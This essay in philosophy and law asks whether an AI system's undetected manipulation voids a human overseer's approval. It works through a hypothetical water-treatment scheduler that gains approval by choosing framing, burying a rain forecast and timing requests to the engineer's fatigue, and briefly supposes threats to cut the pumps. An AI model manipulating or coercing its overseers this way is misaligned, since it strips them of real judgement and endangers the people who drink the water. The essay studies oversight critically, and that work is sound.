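# Why Undetected Manipulation Undermines the Legitimacy of Human Oversight and Consent to AI Actions

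## What approval, consent and oversight are meant to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of giving people the task and the power to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Advocates propose it as a safeguard in fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In practice, it often means that one person reads the system's proposal and approves or rejects it. Approval gives the system moral permission to do something it had no right to do alone. But the system usually also supplies most of what the person knows about the proposal, and it may obtain approval by means other than good reasons. When nobody notices, an approval obtained that way looks like any other. Whether it still gives permission is partly a question about consent, which philosophers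 of medicine and politics have long debated, and partly a question about what AI systems can do to the people who supervise them.

### An engineer and a request

Suppose an AI system schedules the treatment of a city's drinking water and must ask the duty engineer before it makes any large change. One evening it proposes to take one of the plant's four filters out of service overnight and run the other three harder. The engineer approves the change, which would save electricity but leave less spare capacity if rain muddied the river that feeds the plant.

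In version A, the system fairly sets out the saving, the lost reserve and the rain forecast, and mentions that the change could wait two days. An independent log shows the engineer how the system chose what to include and when to ask.

Version B contains no false statement either. But the system can learn from thousands of past requests, and it makes the choices that make approval likely. It writes that the plant will stay within its limits on 99 nights in 100, rather than that the plant will breach them on one. It puts the saving in the first line and the forecast in an attachment. It sends the request near the end of a twelve-hour shift, because this engineer turns down fewer requests when she is tired.

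In version C, the system sends the fair message of version A, but there is no log, and the engineer cannot tell whether she is in A or B. Checking the facts does not help, because they are true in both.

### Consent, and the two roles of approval

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal describes consent as one person agreeing to let another do something to them, under a certain description of what the other will do. A man who lets a physician examine him for testicular cancer has agreed to a medical examination, not to touching as such. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, say that competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. They hold that consent is valid, meaning that it has this effect, only if the person has a capacity for autonomous decisions, chooses voluntarily and has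 some understanding. The questions that Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists as still in debate include how much of each is required and which acts a given consent covers.

Some of Eyal's points about medicine bear directly on the water plant. One popular theory holds that doctors must ask for consent because people would stop trusting medicine if they found out that doctors had not asked. Eyal objects that consent seems necessary even where the public could never find out. Whether a drug leaves chemical traces does not settle whether a doctor may give it by force. Version B uses the same kind of technique as a physician Eyal mentions, who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a grim prognosis so that it feels more hopeful. Eyal treats how far such mild manipulation invalidates consent as an unsettled question.

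The engineer gives approval on the city's behalf, in a role the city gave her, much as a proxy decides for a patient who cannot. Her approval is not quite consent, because the water is not hers and the people who will drink it have not spoken for themselves. But it serves as authorisation because, like consent, it permits the other party to do something it otherwise may not do.

Her approval is also evidence that a change is good, because she knows the plant. Suppose that 80 per cent of the system's proposals are safe and that, given fair information, she approves 95 of every 100 safe changes and 10 of every 100 unsafe ones. Her approval then raises the probability that a change is safe from 80 to about 97 per cent. If skilful presentation leads her to approve 95 of every 100 unsafe changes as well, the probability stays at 80 per cent and her approval no longer provides any evidence of safety.

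A person can provide evidence without being able to authorise an action, and the reverse is also true. A retired engineer with forty years at the plant could give excellent evidence about a change but could not authorise it, while a newcomer on her first night shift could authorise it even though her approval would prove very little. A simulation or a second opinion can substitute for a person's evidence, but only someone else with the same authority can substitute for their authorisation. The survey *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. Evidence may support an action without giving the system permission to take it, and a model may have complete confidence in a decision that it has no right to make.

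Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, gives a philosophical basis for the split between evidence and authorisation. Bob, in hospital after a stroke, understands what his doctor tells him about a feeding tube and refuses it. She could take his refusal seriously, weigh it against the benefits, and operate anyway. She could also weigh it, find that it tips the balance, and leave him alone. In the second case, Groll calls Bob's will "substantially decisive" because it outweighs the other considerations. It is "structurally decisive" when it settles the matter because the decision is Bob's, however the other considerations balance. Groll argues that a doctor can do what Bob wants, because he wants it, and still fail to respect his will if she treats it only as a strong consideration. His contrast does not exactly match the one between evidence and authorisation, since a wish can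 be a reason without being evidence of anything. But it captures what matters for authorisation, which is that the person's yes or no settles the question instead of being one factor in it.

### What oversight adds

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at sufficiently reducing an AI system's risks. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when they judge it necessary, and oversight succeeds if it makes harms fewer and milder. By that test, oversight relies heavily on its evidential role, since it works if the overseer would have caught the bad proposal. The paper also warns of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

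A person's place in the process also matters. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare an approval requirement to a gate, where nothing happens until someone says yes, and a veto to a switch, where the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. The engineer's approval is a gate. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is prepared and placed to monitor from outside the process and step in, which excludes anyone who clicks "approve" without real judgement. One person may both take part in the process and oversee it, at some risk to her critical distance. The water plant example calls for a wider sense of the word, in which an overseer is anyone with the task and the power to approve, correct or stop an AI system's actions. In either sense, effective oversight also requires an ability to assess the system that is at least partly independent of it, a condition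 Baum and Laux set.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier research to list four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (she is not exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. In Version B, the engineer can still refuse and still wants clean water, so the first and last conditions are unaffected. But the framing weakens her knowledge and the timing weakens her self-control. An auditor who checked only for a working "reject" button and good motivation would find no problem.

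Approval can go wrong without any manipulation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a person who meets the prompt "allow this action?" cannot see what authority they are granting. Too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically, while too few may mean they are asked only after an irreversible step. These are failures of design and attention. In version B, however, reading carefully does not protect the engineer.

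### Two senses of legitimacy

People who say that human approval makes an AI system's action "legitimate" may be using the word in a descriptive or a normative sense. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if its power meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains both senses and a related distinction between *de facto* authority, which claims a right to rule and meets with enough acquiescence, and legitimate authority, which has that right. Some theorists don't separate the two senses so sharply. David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing in it is not enough.

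Because the manipulation is undetected, we have to choose which sense of "legitimacy" we mean. In version B the engineer and her manager are content, and the city accepts the decision as it accepts every other, so the approval is fully legitimate in Weber's sense. If something is wrong with the approval, it lies in its moral standing. The word therefore has to mean the standing that makes a use of power rightful, rather than merely accepted. A fairly won approval can have this standing even if the change it authorises turns out to be a mistake, just as John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust.

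### Manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most proposals into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason would fit subliminal advertising, if such advertising worked as people imagine. Few real tactics bypass deliberation so completely, so some philosophers broaden the account to cover any non-rational influence on a decision. The account is then too broad, because it includes dressing up for a job interview. The impression this makes is a poor guide to how the person will normally look or work, but it would be odd to call it manipulation.

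Trickery accounts of manipulation start from deception and extend it beyond false beliefs. In the version that Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on what matters less for the choice. The point about attention closely fits version B, where the engineer believes nothing false but focuses on the saving when she should focus on the rain. Nagging is a counterexample to trickery accounts, because a teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month is manipulating without tricking anyone.

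The pressure account explains nagging better. It places manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that a refusal will upset him, so the patient, though unconvinced, takes the drug to stay on good terms with him. But the account doesn't cover Shakespeare's Iago, who uses a dropped handkerchief to make Othello suspect his wife without putting any pressure on him.

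Several philosophers respond by joining the accounts with an "or". On a definition of this kind, which is enough for the question of approval, manipulation is influence that changes a person's beliefs, desires or choices by tricking, pressuring or bypassing their reasoning instead of giving them good reasons. Noggle points out that such a definition does not explain what the different forms have in common. He has more recently argued that all of them induce a mistake. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions and that there are no sharp boundaries between cases. Courts need definitions they can enforce, and engineers who want to rule out manipulation inside an AI system need even more exact ones.

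Version B seems to be manipulation, even though some framing is inevitable in any message, including version A. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation by its 90 per cent survival rate or its 10 per cent fatality rate, or choose which to give first. Noggle compares this to a crowded subway car, where Jones is bound to bump into his fellow passengers but has no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival for the same job out of the door. The system in version B similarly chooses its framing to get a yes, whether or not that framing helps the engineer see what is at stake.

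The system doesn't need anything like a human motive either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system trained with rewards for approval, clicks or watching time may learn manipulative behaviour that no designer intended. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation in the full sense. Michael Klenk's account would allow it, because he defines manipulators as people who disregard whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the target. A definition based on how the influence works, rather than on what the influencer intended, can leave this dispute open.

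### Covert influence, and influence that no one could detect

Manipulation is often covert, and covertness is dangerous where it occurs, but it seems better not to treat it as essential. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Noggle quotes, hold that "manipulation is hidden influence". Much of it is hidden because a target who notices an influence can take it into account. An engineer who knew why the request came at the end of her shift would leave it until morning. Yet guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging work openly. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip has either found it irresistible, which makes it coercion, or knowingly given in to a bad reason. But the definition then excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

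The plant example makes it easier to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, coercion and deception. A system that persuades the engineer openly gives her reasons to weigh. One that coerces her, say by threatening to shut down the pumps unless she agrees, leaves her reasoning intact but takes away her acceptable options. Manipulation instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", in Joseph Raz's phrase. Deception gives her a false belief, for example through a forecast of dry weather when the system expects rain. Most trickery accounts count deception as a form of manipulation, but version B shows that manipulation doesn't require deception.

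Undetected manipulation is manipulation that neither the person influenced nor anyone checking on their behalf has noticed so far. Undetectable manipulation is a stronger notion, and it always depends on the abilities, tools and time of the person looking for it. The engineer may be unable to spot version B from a single message, while an analyst with a year of requests could plot approvals against hours on shift and see the pattern in an afternoon. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum include a little of the stronger notion in their definition when they describe influence that people "couldn't easily become aware of".

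Asking people whether something has steered them is a poor test. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be wrong about how a system works, that its designers may not understand it either, and that the question itself can prompt a yes. In 2023 they concluded that, without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, no one could rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people. In Version C, the engineer likewise cannot rule out manipulation, although the system happens to be honest.

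Did her approval in version B authorise the change? It may matter that she would also have approved the change if the message had been fair, or that the night stayed dry and the water clean. In version C the system has done nothing wrong, but she cannot know that when she approves. Does her approval authorise the change in that case, and if not, what would she or the city have to know first? How often are the people who approve the actions of real AI systems in her position?

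## The philosophical argument that engineered approval gives no permission

On one view, the engineer in version B never authorised the filter change. She clicked "approve" knowing that this would give permission and intending to give it, but the permission was void because of how the system obtained it. The argument for this view has five steps.

1. A person's approval permits an act because it expresses that person's own judgement about whether the act may go ahead.
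2. If the party seeking approval gets it by manipulation, that party's aim takes the place of the person's judgement in settling the answer.
3. So approval obtained by manipulation does not permit the act.
4. Whether anyone notices the manipulation makes no difference to what settled the answer.
5. So undetected manipulation removes permission just as detected manipulation does.

Lines 3 and 5 are conclusions, so anyone who thinks that her approval was good has to deny one of the other three.

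The first premise explains why anyone asks the engineer at all. The city has left the decision to her, which makes her will structurally decisive in Groll's sense. A critic could reply that approval works more like an auction bid, where a raised hand commits the bidder whatever he was thinking. Such conventions are useful, and oversight needs some of them, but nobody thinks a signature obtained at gunpoint permits an operation. The critic can make exceptions for force and fraud, but then has to explain why those invalidate a signature and bad handwriting does not. The obvious explanation is that force and fraud stop the answer from being the signer's own, which is the first premise again.

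The aim in the second premise can be whatever outcome the system's training rewarded, in this case the engineer's approval. In version A, her answer depends on the plant and the weather, since a forecast of heavy rain would probably have led her to refuse. In version B, the system would have responded to a worse forecast by hiding it better. Massimo Renzo, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that manipulators serve their own ends by exploiting a person's ability to respond to reasons, rather than by switching it off. This would explain why a manipulated decision can feel normal to the person making it.

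Sarah Buss denies that manipulation takes away autonomy. She argues that it leaves people able to choose and usually relies on their choosing. She also argues that an autonomous person would not rationally refuse all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Buss is right that the engineer made a choice. But permission requires the engineer's judgement on the question the city gave her, and she can make a choice without making that judgement. The point about courtship also applies poorly to an overseer. People may welcome some artifice in romance, but the engineer could not agree to let the system steer her answers without ceasing to do her job.

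### Why it makes no difference that nobody noticed

The first three lines of the argument do not depend on what anyone knows, just as a forged signature is still forged if the bank fails to spot it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) warns that public belief is only a rough guide to whether the people who run automated decision systems hold their power legitimately. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct became public. The paper adds that people become more reluctant to re-examine an institution as it becomes part of daily life, and that automated systems give an illusion of objectivity. Both effects would help version B stay hidden at a plant where the system has been writing the requests for years.

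But if nobody notices the manipulation, the engineer can't respond to it. If she learns at midnight why the request came when it did, she can withdraw her approval and bring the fourth filter back before the rain. Or she can read the forecast, decide that the change is sensible after all, and approve it again, this time validly. If she never finds out, the defective approval stands and is recorded as another case in which a qualified person examined the system's proposal and found it sound. A manager who later considers giving the system more freedom will count it in the system's favour.

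In version C the message was fair, so on this argument the engineer's approval does authorise the change. But neither she nor the city can tell whether it was fair, so neither can rely on the approval with much confidence.

### Consent in medicine

Medical ethicists have long attached a similar condition to consent. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden, Beauchamp and King, 1986) defines informed consent as an "autonomous authorization". A patient gives it if she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. *Historical Context of the Western Bioethics Approach to Autonomy* summarises the requirement of freedom from control as ruling out control by influences that would "engineer the outcome", which fits version B well.

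Faden, Beauchamp and King distinguish authorising from assenting. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal assents to it but does not give permission, and patients often submit to doctors in the same way. People who authorise an act use their own authority to give someone else the right to do it, and they take on some of the responsibility. The engineer meets most of the conditions for authorising, because she knows what she is granting, intends to grant it and has the main facts. The case against her approval therefore rests mostly on the system's control over her answer. If the approval counts anyway, she also shares the blame for a decision that the system steered her into.

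The approval in version B is invalid because of how the system got it, not because the change was the system's idea. On Faden, Beauchamp and King's account, where a proposal comes from is "a matter of indifference", and a patient could even authorise a doctor to make all her treatment decisions.

"Informed consent" also has an institutional sense, in which it means consent that satisfies the rules in force, whether or not it is autonomous. Faden, Beauchamp and King give the example of Carol, a nineteen-year-old who decides, after long thought, to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her decision is autonomous, but her consent has no legal effect because the age of consent to surgery where she lives is twenty-one. Version B is the reverse case, because the right person received true information and approved through the right channel, which would satisfy most rule books, yet she gave no autonomous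 authorisation. Institutions like such rules because they find procedures easier to monitor than a patient's autonomy. Some of the rules still protect autonomy. For example, a one-day wait between request and action, which Faden, Beauchamp and King mention, would have given the engineer time to reconsider after a night's sleep.

Medicine supports line 3 more firmly than it supports calling version B manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines consent but agree far less about which influences are manipulative. Anyone who doubts line 3 can also doubt Faden, Beauchamp and King's definition, because it includes freedom from control. But they justify this condition on the grounds that people who authorise something have to do it on their own authority.

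### Williams on acceptance that power has produced

Bernard Williams arrived at a similar condition from political philosophy. His essay *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory* (2005), reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, begins with the need for order, protection and safety, which a state has to supply without becoming a threat to them. The Spartans plainly dominated the Helots, whom they enslaved and openly regarded as enemies. For a time, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots on taking office. But a state that coerces people and also tells them that it would be wrong to fight back claims authority over them, so it owes each of them a justification that goes beyond its power to coerce. Williams calls this the Basic Legitimation Demand.

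A state could too easily meet the demand to justify its power by drilling people into accepting whatever justification it offers. So Williams adds the "critical theory principle", under which acceptance of a justification does not count if it is produced by the coercive power being justified. He thinks the principle is sound but admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" that power.

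In his earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams proposed a counterfactual test. As Prinz and Rossi explain in *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*, the test is whether people would still hold a belief if they realised how they had come to hold it. Williams imagined people starting from what they now believe and working through a process of criticism. He did not want them to judge only by their present beliefs, because almost anything would pass, or the test to be applied from a wholly external standpoint, because it would then add little.

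If the engineer in version B learned that the system chose the hour and the wording because they made approval more likely, she might check the forecast again and approve the change a second time. But she would hardly think her first approval had settled the matter, so that approval fails the test. The engineer in version A would learn that the system mentioned the rain because rain affects the filters, which gives her no reason to reconsider.

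The analogy with a state is inexact in places. The system does not coerce the engineer, and the power it is asking for, to run the plant differently, is not quite the power that produces her approval, which is control over what she reads and when. The reasoning is more circular when the approval concerns the system itself, for instance whether it should keep writing the requests. Williams's basic objection applies in both cases, though, because acceptance cannot justify the power that produced it. The people who drink the water could fairly ask why a machine may take risks with it, and the engineer's agreement is a poor answer if the machine arranged that agreement.

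Prinz and Rossi suspect that Williams's principle depends on a moral ideal of autonomy, because he hopes it will free people from "being in the power of another". This would conflict with his aim of not basing his theory of legitimacy on a morality prior to politics. An argument about consent doesn't have this problem, because it can appeal to autonomy openly.

### Aytac's and Newey's criticisms

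Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that Williams's principle detects a flaw in people's knowledge instead of the domination it is supposed to detect. Accepting a ruler's authority only because the ruler taught you to is circular, like trusting a witness on the witness's own word. But this circularity can arise without anyone dominating the believer. Aytac imagines a ruler whose discrimination against outsiders gives the insiders a strong sense of shared identity with the ruler, so they accept the ruler's claim to power out of loyalty. Their acceptance fails the principle because the ruler's power produced it. Yet the ruler coerced only the outsiders, and the same loyalty may cloud the ruler's judgement too. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who becomes careless about her safety after the police arrest an aggressor, because the arrest influences her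 without coercing her.

Aytac's revised principle therefore discounts acceptance only when the power that produced it also acts, directly or indirectly, on the people who accept. It still discounts acceptance gained through manipulation, because manipulators use information that they keep from their targets. The system in version B has a record that the engineer lacks of when she tends to say yes, so her approval fails the revised principle too. The criticism weakens Williams's theory of the state more than it weakens the argument about consent, because ignorance alone can undermine permission. If a patient agrees to an operation after an honest mix-up over her test results, nobody has dominated her, but her consent is still in doubt.

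Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, doubts that the test gives definite answers. He takes the test to be whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Consider a citizen whom the state indoctrinated as a child. Without the indoctrination, she rejects the regime in some possible worlds and accepts it in others, and it is unclear which worlds should count. Newey also thinks the test may reject too much. Schools may force pupils to learn Boyle's law, but that makes neither the law nor the pupils' acceptance of it less valid. He suspects that people use their existing political views to judge whether others have really accepted a regime.

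Part of this objection does not apply to Williams's own version of the test, in which the person has still been schooled but now knows about it. A pupil who looks into why she believes Boyle's law will find experiments she can repeat, but a subject who discovers that she accepts her rulers only because they trained her to has no such independent support for accepting them.

Newey's complaint about indefiniteness is harder to answer, although it matters less at a water plant than in the history of a whole society. The city could send requests at random hours for a year, or alternate the two wordings, and see how much the approval rate changed. That would measure the effect on approvals in general, but it would not show what this engineer would have done on this evening. Testing how she reacts to an explanation is also open to manipulation, because her reaction would depend on who explained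 the system's methods and how. A hostile account could put her off a good change.

### When the person endorses the result

Williams's test also relies on the standards the person brings to it, and manipulation can change those. Suppose the system has emphasized savings and played down reserve capacity in every request for two years. The engineer now sincerely believes that a good plant runs lean. When someone explains how she came to believe this, she is grateful for the lesson, so her approval passes the test.

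The same case is a problem for any theory that makes autonomy depend only on a person's present attitudes. On a simple version of Harry Frankfurt's view, a desire is someone's own if, on reflection, she wants to be moved by it, and the engineer does want this. Theories that also consider a desire's history can explain what is wrong. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her self-reflection must also have been uninhibited, and she must not be deceiving herself. On this theory, the engineer's gratitude doesn't settle whether she is autonomous, because she might well have objected to the process had she seen it happening.

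Alfred Mele gives a starker example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a very hard-working philosopher who developed her values through her own choices. Beth is more easy-going until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her values just like Ann's. Both women now endorse the way they live. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

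The engineer's case is less extreme than Beth's, because the system changed one professional attitude in small steps, many of which the engineer could have resisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates "global" manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's mind, from the ordinary kind, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are related. If Mele's verdict on Beth applies to the engineer at all, it applies only to a degree. Nothing in the engineer's present state of mind would reveal the manipulation to someone checking her approval. She might think and talk in exactly the same way if an excellent mentor had persuaded her to run the plant lean. The checker could tell the two histories apart only with a record of what the system showed her over the two years.

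### Ordinary influences and unavoidable framing

The first premise needs only a distinction between kinds of influence. It should not require that a person's judgement be free of outside causes, because mentors, parents and newspapers are outside causes too. Some philosophers argue that if earlier causes determine everything people do, then nobody is any freer than a victim of global manipulation. If they are right and consent requires that kind of freedom, then in such a world every consent anyone has given is void, including the approval in version A. The distinction between kinds of influence avoids this result. A forecast influences the engineer because rain matters to the filters, whereas the late hour influences her because she is tired, and the system chose the hour for that reason. If a slow network had delayed the request instead, she would have been just as tired and her approval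 just as weak as evidence, but the party seeking her permission would not have used her tiredness to get it.

Framing is harder to deal with, because the system has to word its request somehow. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for subtle influences that steer people towards better choices without coercing them. Defenders of nudges often argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it might as well be the fruit. Noggle's comparison with the crowded subway shows that this does not excuse every deliberate use of influence, but it does not show that every deliberate choice of words is manipulative. For example, a surgeon may deliberately quote a survival rate because patients tend to misread the fatality rate.

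Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. For requests for permission, it seems more promising to ask why the requester chose the wording. A system that gives both figures in random order, or uses the wording that leaves readers best able to say what could go wrong, influences the engineer without replacing her judgement with its own aim. Good intentions towards the city would not excuse version B. Renzo holds that benevolent manipulators still impose an end on people, because they do not leave those people free to decide whether and how to pursue their own good.

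### Mild manipulation and right decisions

The manipulation in version B may still seem too mild to void the approval. Faden, Beauchamp and King require only a *substantial* absence of control, so their account tolerates some control. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) describes a Dr Khan, who could encourage patients to join his study by playing on their respect for the medical profession. This would be neither coercion nor undue inducement, and Mandava and Millum ask how much of such subtle manipulation is acceptable.

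There should surely be some threshold, since a pleasant typeface should not void an approval. But it is hard to judge from a single message how much control an influence gives. In the earlier example, 80 of every 100 proposals are safe. With fair messages, the engineer approves 76 of the 80 safe changes and 2 of the 20 unsafe ones. With skilful presentation, she still approves 76 safe changes but also approves 19 unsafe ones. If the manipulation never turns a yes into a no, she gives 17 of her 95 approvals only because of it, all for unsafe changes, even though every message might have looked harmless.

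The engineer would also have given the other 78 approvals in response to a fair message. They remain valid if manipulation voids an approval only when it changes the answer from no to yes. On a stricter reading, manipulation voids any approval it actually settled, including one she would have given anyway. The stricter reading fits the first premise better. If I forge the signature of a friend who would gladly have signed, I still do not have her permission. But even the stricter reading does not void an approval when the manipulation failed. If the engineer opened the attachment, weighed the rain and still said yes, her own judgement settled the matter.

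A good outcome does not supply the missing permission either. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, separate who may exercise power from how they exercise it and for what ends. Magistrate Smith is entitled to set someone's bail conditions, but Joe is not, even if he has better judgement. The dry night and clean water show that the filter change did no harm, but not that the system had permission to make it.

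Sometimes the outcome matters more than permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. He may well have been right, but nobody would say she consented. Similarly, if a system tricked the engineer into a change that saved the city from contaminated water, the danger to the city might justify the trick, but the engineer's approval would add nothing to that justification.

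## What courts and surveys say about consent won by deception or influence

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a gift or contract stands when one person may have steered another into it but nobody can prove it. English judges handle such cases under the doctrine of undue influence. The doctrine is part of equity, a body of rules that developed alongside the common law to deal with unfair conduct the common law did not cover.

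Ridge (2003), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, describes the leading case of Allcard v Skinner (1887). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood that had a rule of poverty, and transferred all her assets to its lady superior, Miss Skinner. Some time after leaving, she sued to recover them. The judges found that nobody had deceived her or pressured her beyond the vows and rules. Miss Skinner had gained nothing personally, and most of the money had gone to charitable work. All three judges still thought the gift open to challenge, because Miss Allcard had promised to obey her superior and not to seek outside advice without permission, and so had never had a real chance to think the gift over independently. Lord Justice Lindley said that courts went this far to protect people from influence in circumstances that "render proof of it impossible". Two of the judges, however, held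 that Miss Allcard had waited too long to sue.

### Etridge, step by step

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, restated the doctrine in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). It heard eight appeals involving wives who had offered their share of the family home as security for debts owed by their husbands or their husbands' businesses. In seven, a bank was trying to enforce the security and the wife argued that her husband had used undue influence to get her signature. Lord Nicholls gave the main speech, which *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's guide to the case law, still treats as the most authoritative. He drew on an 1807 judgment in which Lord Eldon said that what matters is "how the intention was produced", not whether the person knew what she was doing.

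A person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. If she has no direct evidence, such as a threat, she can normally do so by establishing two facts. The first is that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives in that relationship do not readily account for it. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to drop the second requirement, since courts would then have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent.

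Once she has proved both facts, the court may infer that the other party abused his influence, and he has to produce evidence against that inference. Lawyers call this the presumption of undue influence. In certain relationships, including doctor and patient, solicitor and client, and parent and child, the court separately presumes that one party had influence over the other, and no evidence can rebut that presumption. But the court does not presume that the party misused the influence unless the transaction also calls for explanation. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband large financial benefits.

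People usually rebut the presumption of abuse by showing that the person had independent advice. Lord Nicholls warned that such advice is not conclusive, since someone can fully understand what she is giving away and still be acting under another person's influence. Rebutting the presumption also takes a stronger explanation when the transaction is worse for her.

The Court of Appeal applied these rules in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002). Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, gave £297,005 to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who provided his meals and paid his bills. The gift was almost 92 per cent of his liquid assets, and cashing in the investments exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000. The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that Osborn had done nothing to encourage it. The Court of Appeal still set it aside, because Osborn had never told him how much he was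 giving or how little it would leave him, and he had taken no advice. Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook's statement that "the problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence."

Judges have given different reasons for the presumption. For Lord Nicholls, it helps a court infer what probably happened, because trust combined with an odd transaction is evidence of abuse. In Hammond, the judges followed Allcard and said that they intervene as a matter of public policy, so even blameless conduct by the recipient would not be a defence. The difference matters for version C, in which the system sent the engineer a fair message but kept no log. Her approval would be set aside on Lord Nicholls's account only if the evidence suggested that the system had steered her, but on the public policy account it could be set aside even though the system was honest, because nobody could show that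 it was. The public policy account therefore goes further than the philosophical argument, on which her approval in version C is valid but hard to rely on.

### Voidable, not void

Undue influence makes a contract voidable, which means that it binds both sides until the influenced party has it set aside, a remedy called rescission. A void contract, by contrast, never has legal effect. The influenced party can lose the right to rescind through delay, as Miss Allcard did. If nobody discovers the influence, the contract stays in force.

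This rule seems to count against the claim that undetected manipulation removes permission just as detected manipulation does, but there are practical reasons for it. Other people may have relied on the contract, and the influenced party may want to keep it. Letting her choose does not imply that her consent was sound until she complained. It also doesn't always matter whether she would have complained. Ridge describes an Australian case, Quek v Beggs, in which a dying woman gave most of her property to her Baptist pastor and never changed her mind. Her children sued after her death, and the court set the gifts aside.

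The banks in Etridge had not influenced anyone themselves, but they wanted to rely on signatures that the husbands might have obtained improperly, much as the city relies on an approval that its scheduling system may have engineered. Lord Nicholls held that a lender is "put on inquiry" whenever one person guarantees another's debts and the relationship between them is not commercial. The lender must then take reasonable steps to make sure that the wife understands the risk, usually by getting written confirmation from a solicitor who has met her without her husband present. It need not investigate what went on between the couple. If it takes no such steps, the court treats it as knowing about any undue influence. Lord Nicholls conceded that some husbands would still mislead or pressure their wives, and that only a ban on such guarantees could prevent it.

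### How far the doctrine fits an AI system and its overseer

The doctrine suits the engineer's position in some ways. She depends on the system for most of what she knows about a proposal. Whoever runs the system has the records and is far better placed than she is to show how it chose the wording and timing, so it seems fair that they should have to explain those choices. The House of Lords did not limit the doctrine to relationships of trust, so it could still cover an overseer who is supposed to be wary of the system. Lord Nicholls also mentioned reliance, dependence and vulnerability. It doesn't matter that the system has no use for money, since Miss Skinner kept none of Miss Allcard's.

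The requirement that the transaction call for explanation is a bigger obstacle. A proposal to save electricity by resting a filter overnight is as unremarkable as a Christmas present. Across 100 proposals, skilful presentation wins approval for 17 extra unsafe changes. That pattern would certainly call for explanation, but the engineer approves the proposals one at a time. Courts also tolerate some salesmanship. Lord Nicholls said that some exaggeration is natural when a husband describes the prospects of his business, and a judge might take the same view of "99 nights in 100".

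The parties also fit the doctrine poorly. The engineer gives away nothing of her own, and the system cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. If the city buys the system from a supplier, the dispute is between two organisations, and Lord Nicholls thought that people in business could generally look after themselves. The doctrine can still apply to working relationships. In an earlier case, a junior employee called Miss Burch had put up her flat as security for the debts of her employer's company, and the Court of Appeal held that the bank should have been on its guard. The remedy fits worst of all, because a court can order Mrs Osborn to repay the money but has no way to recover water that the city has already drunk.

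### The EU's AI Act

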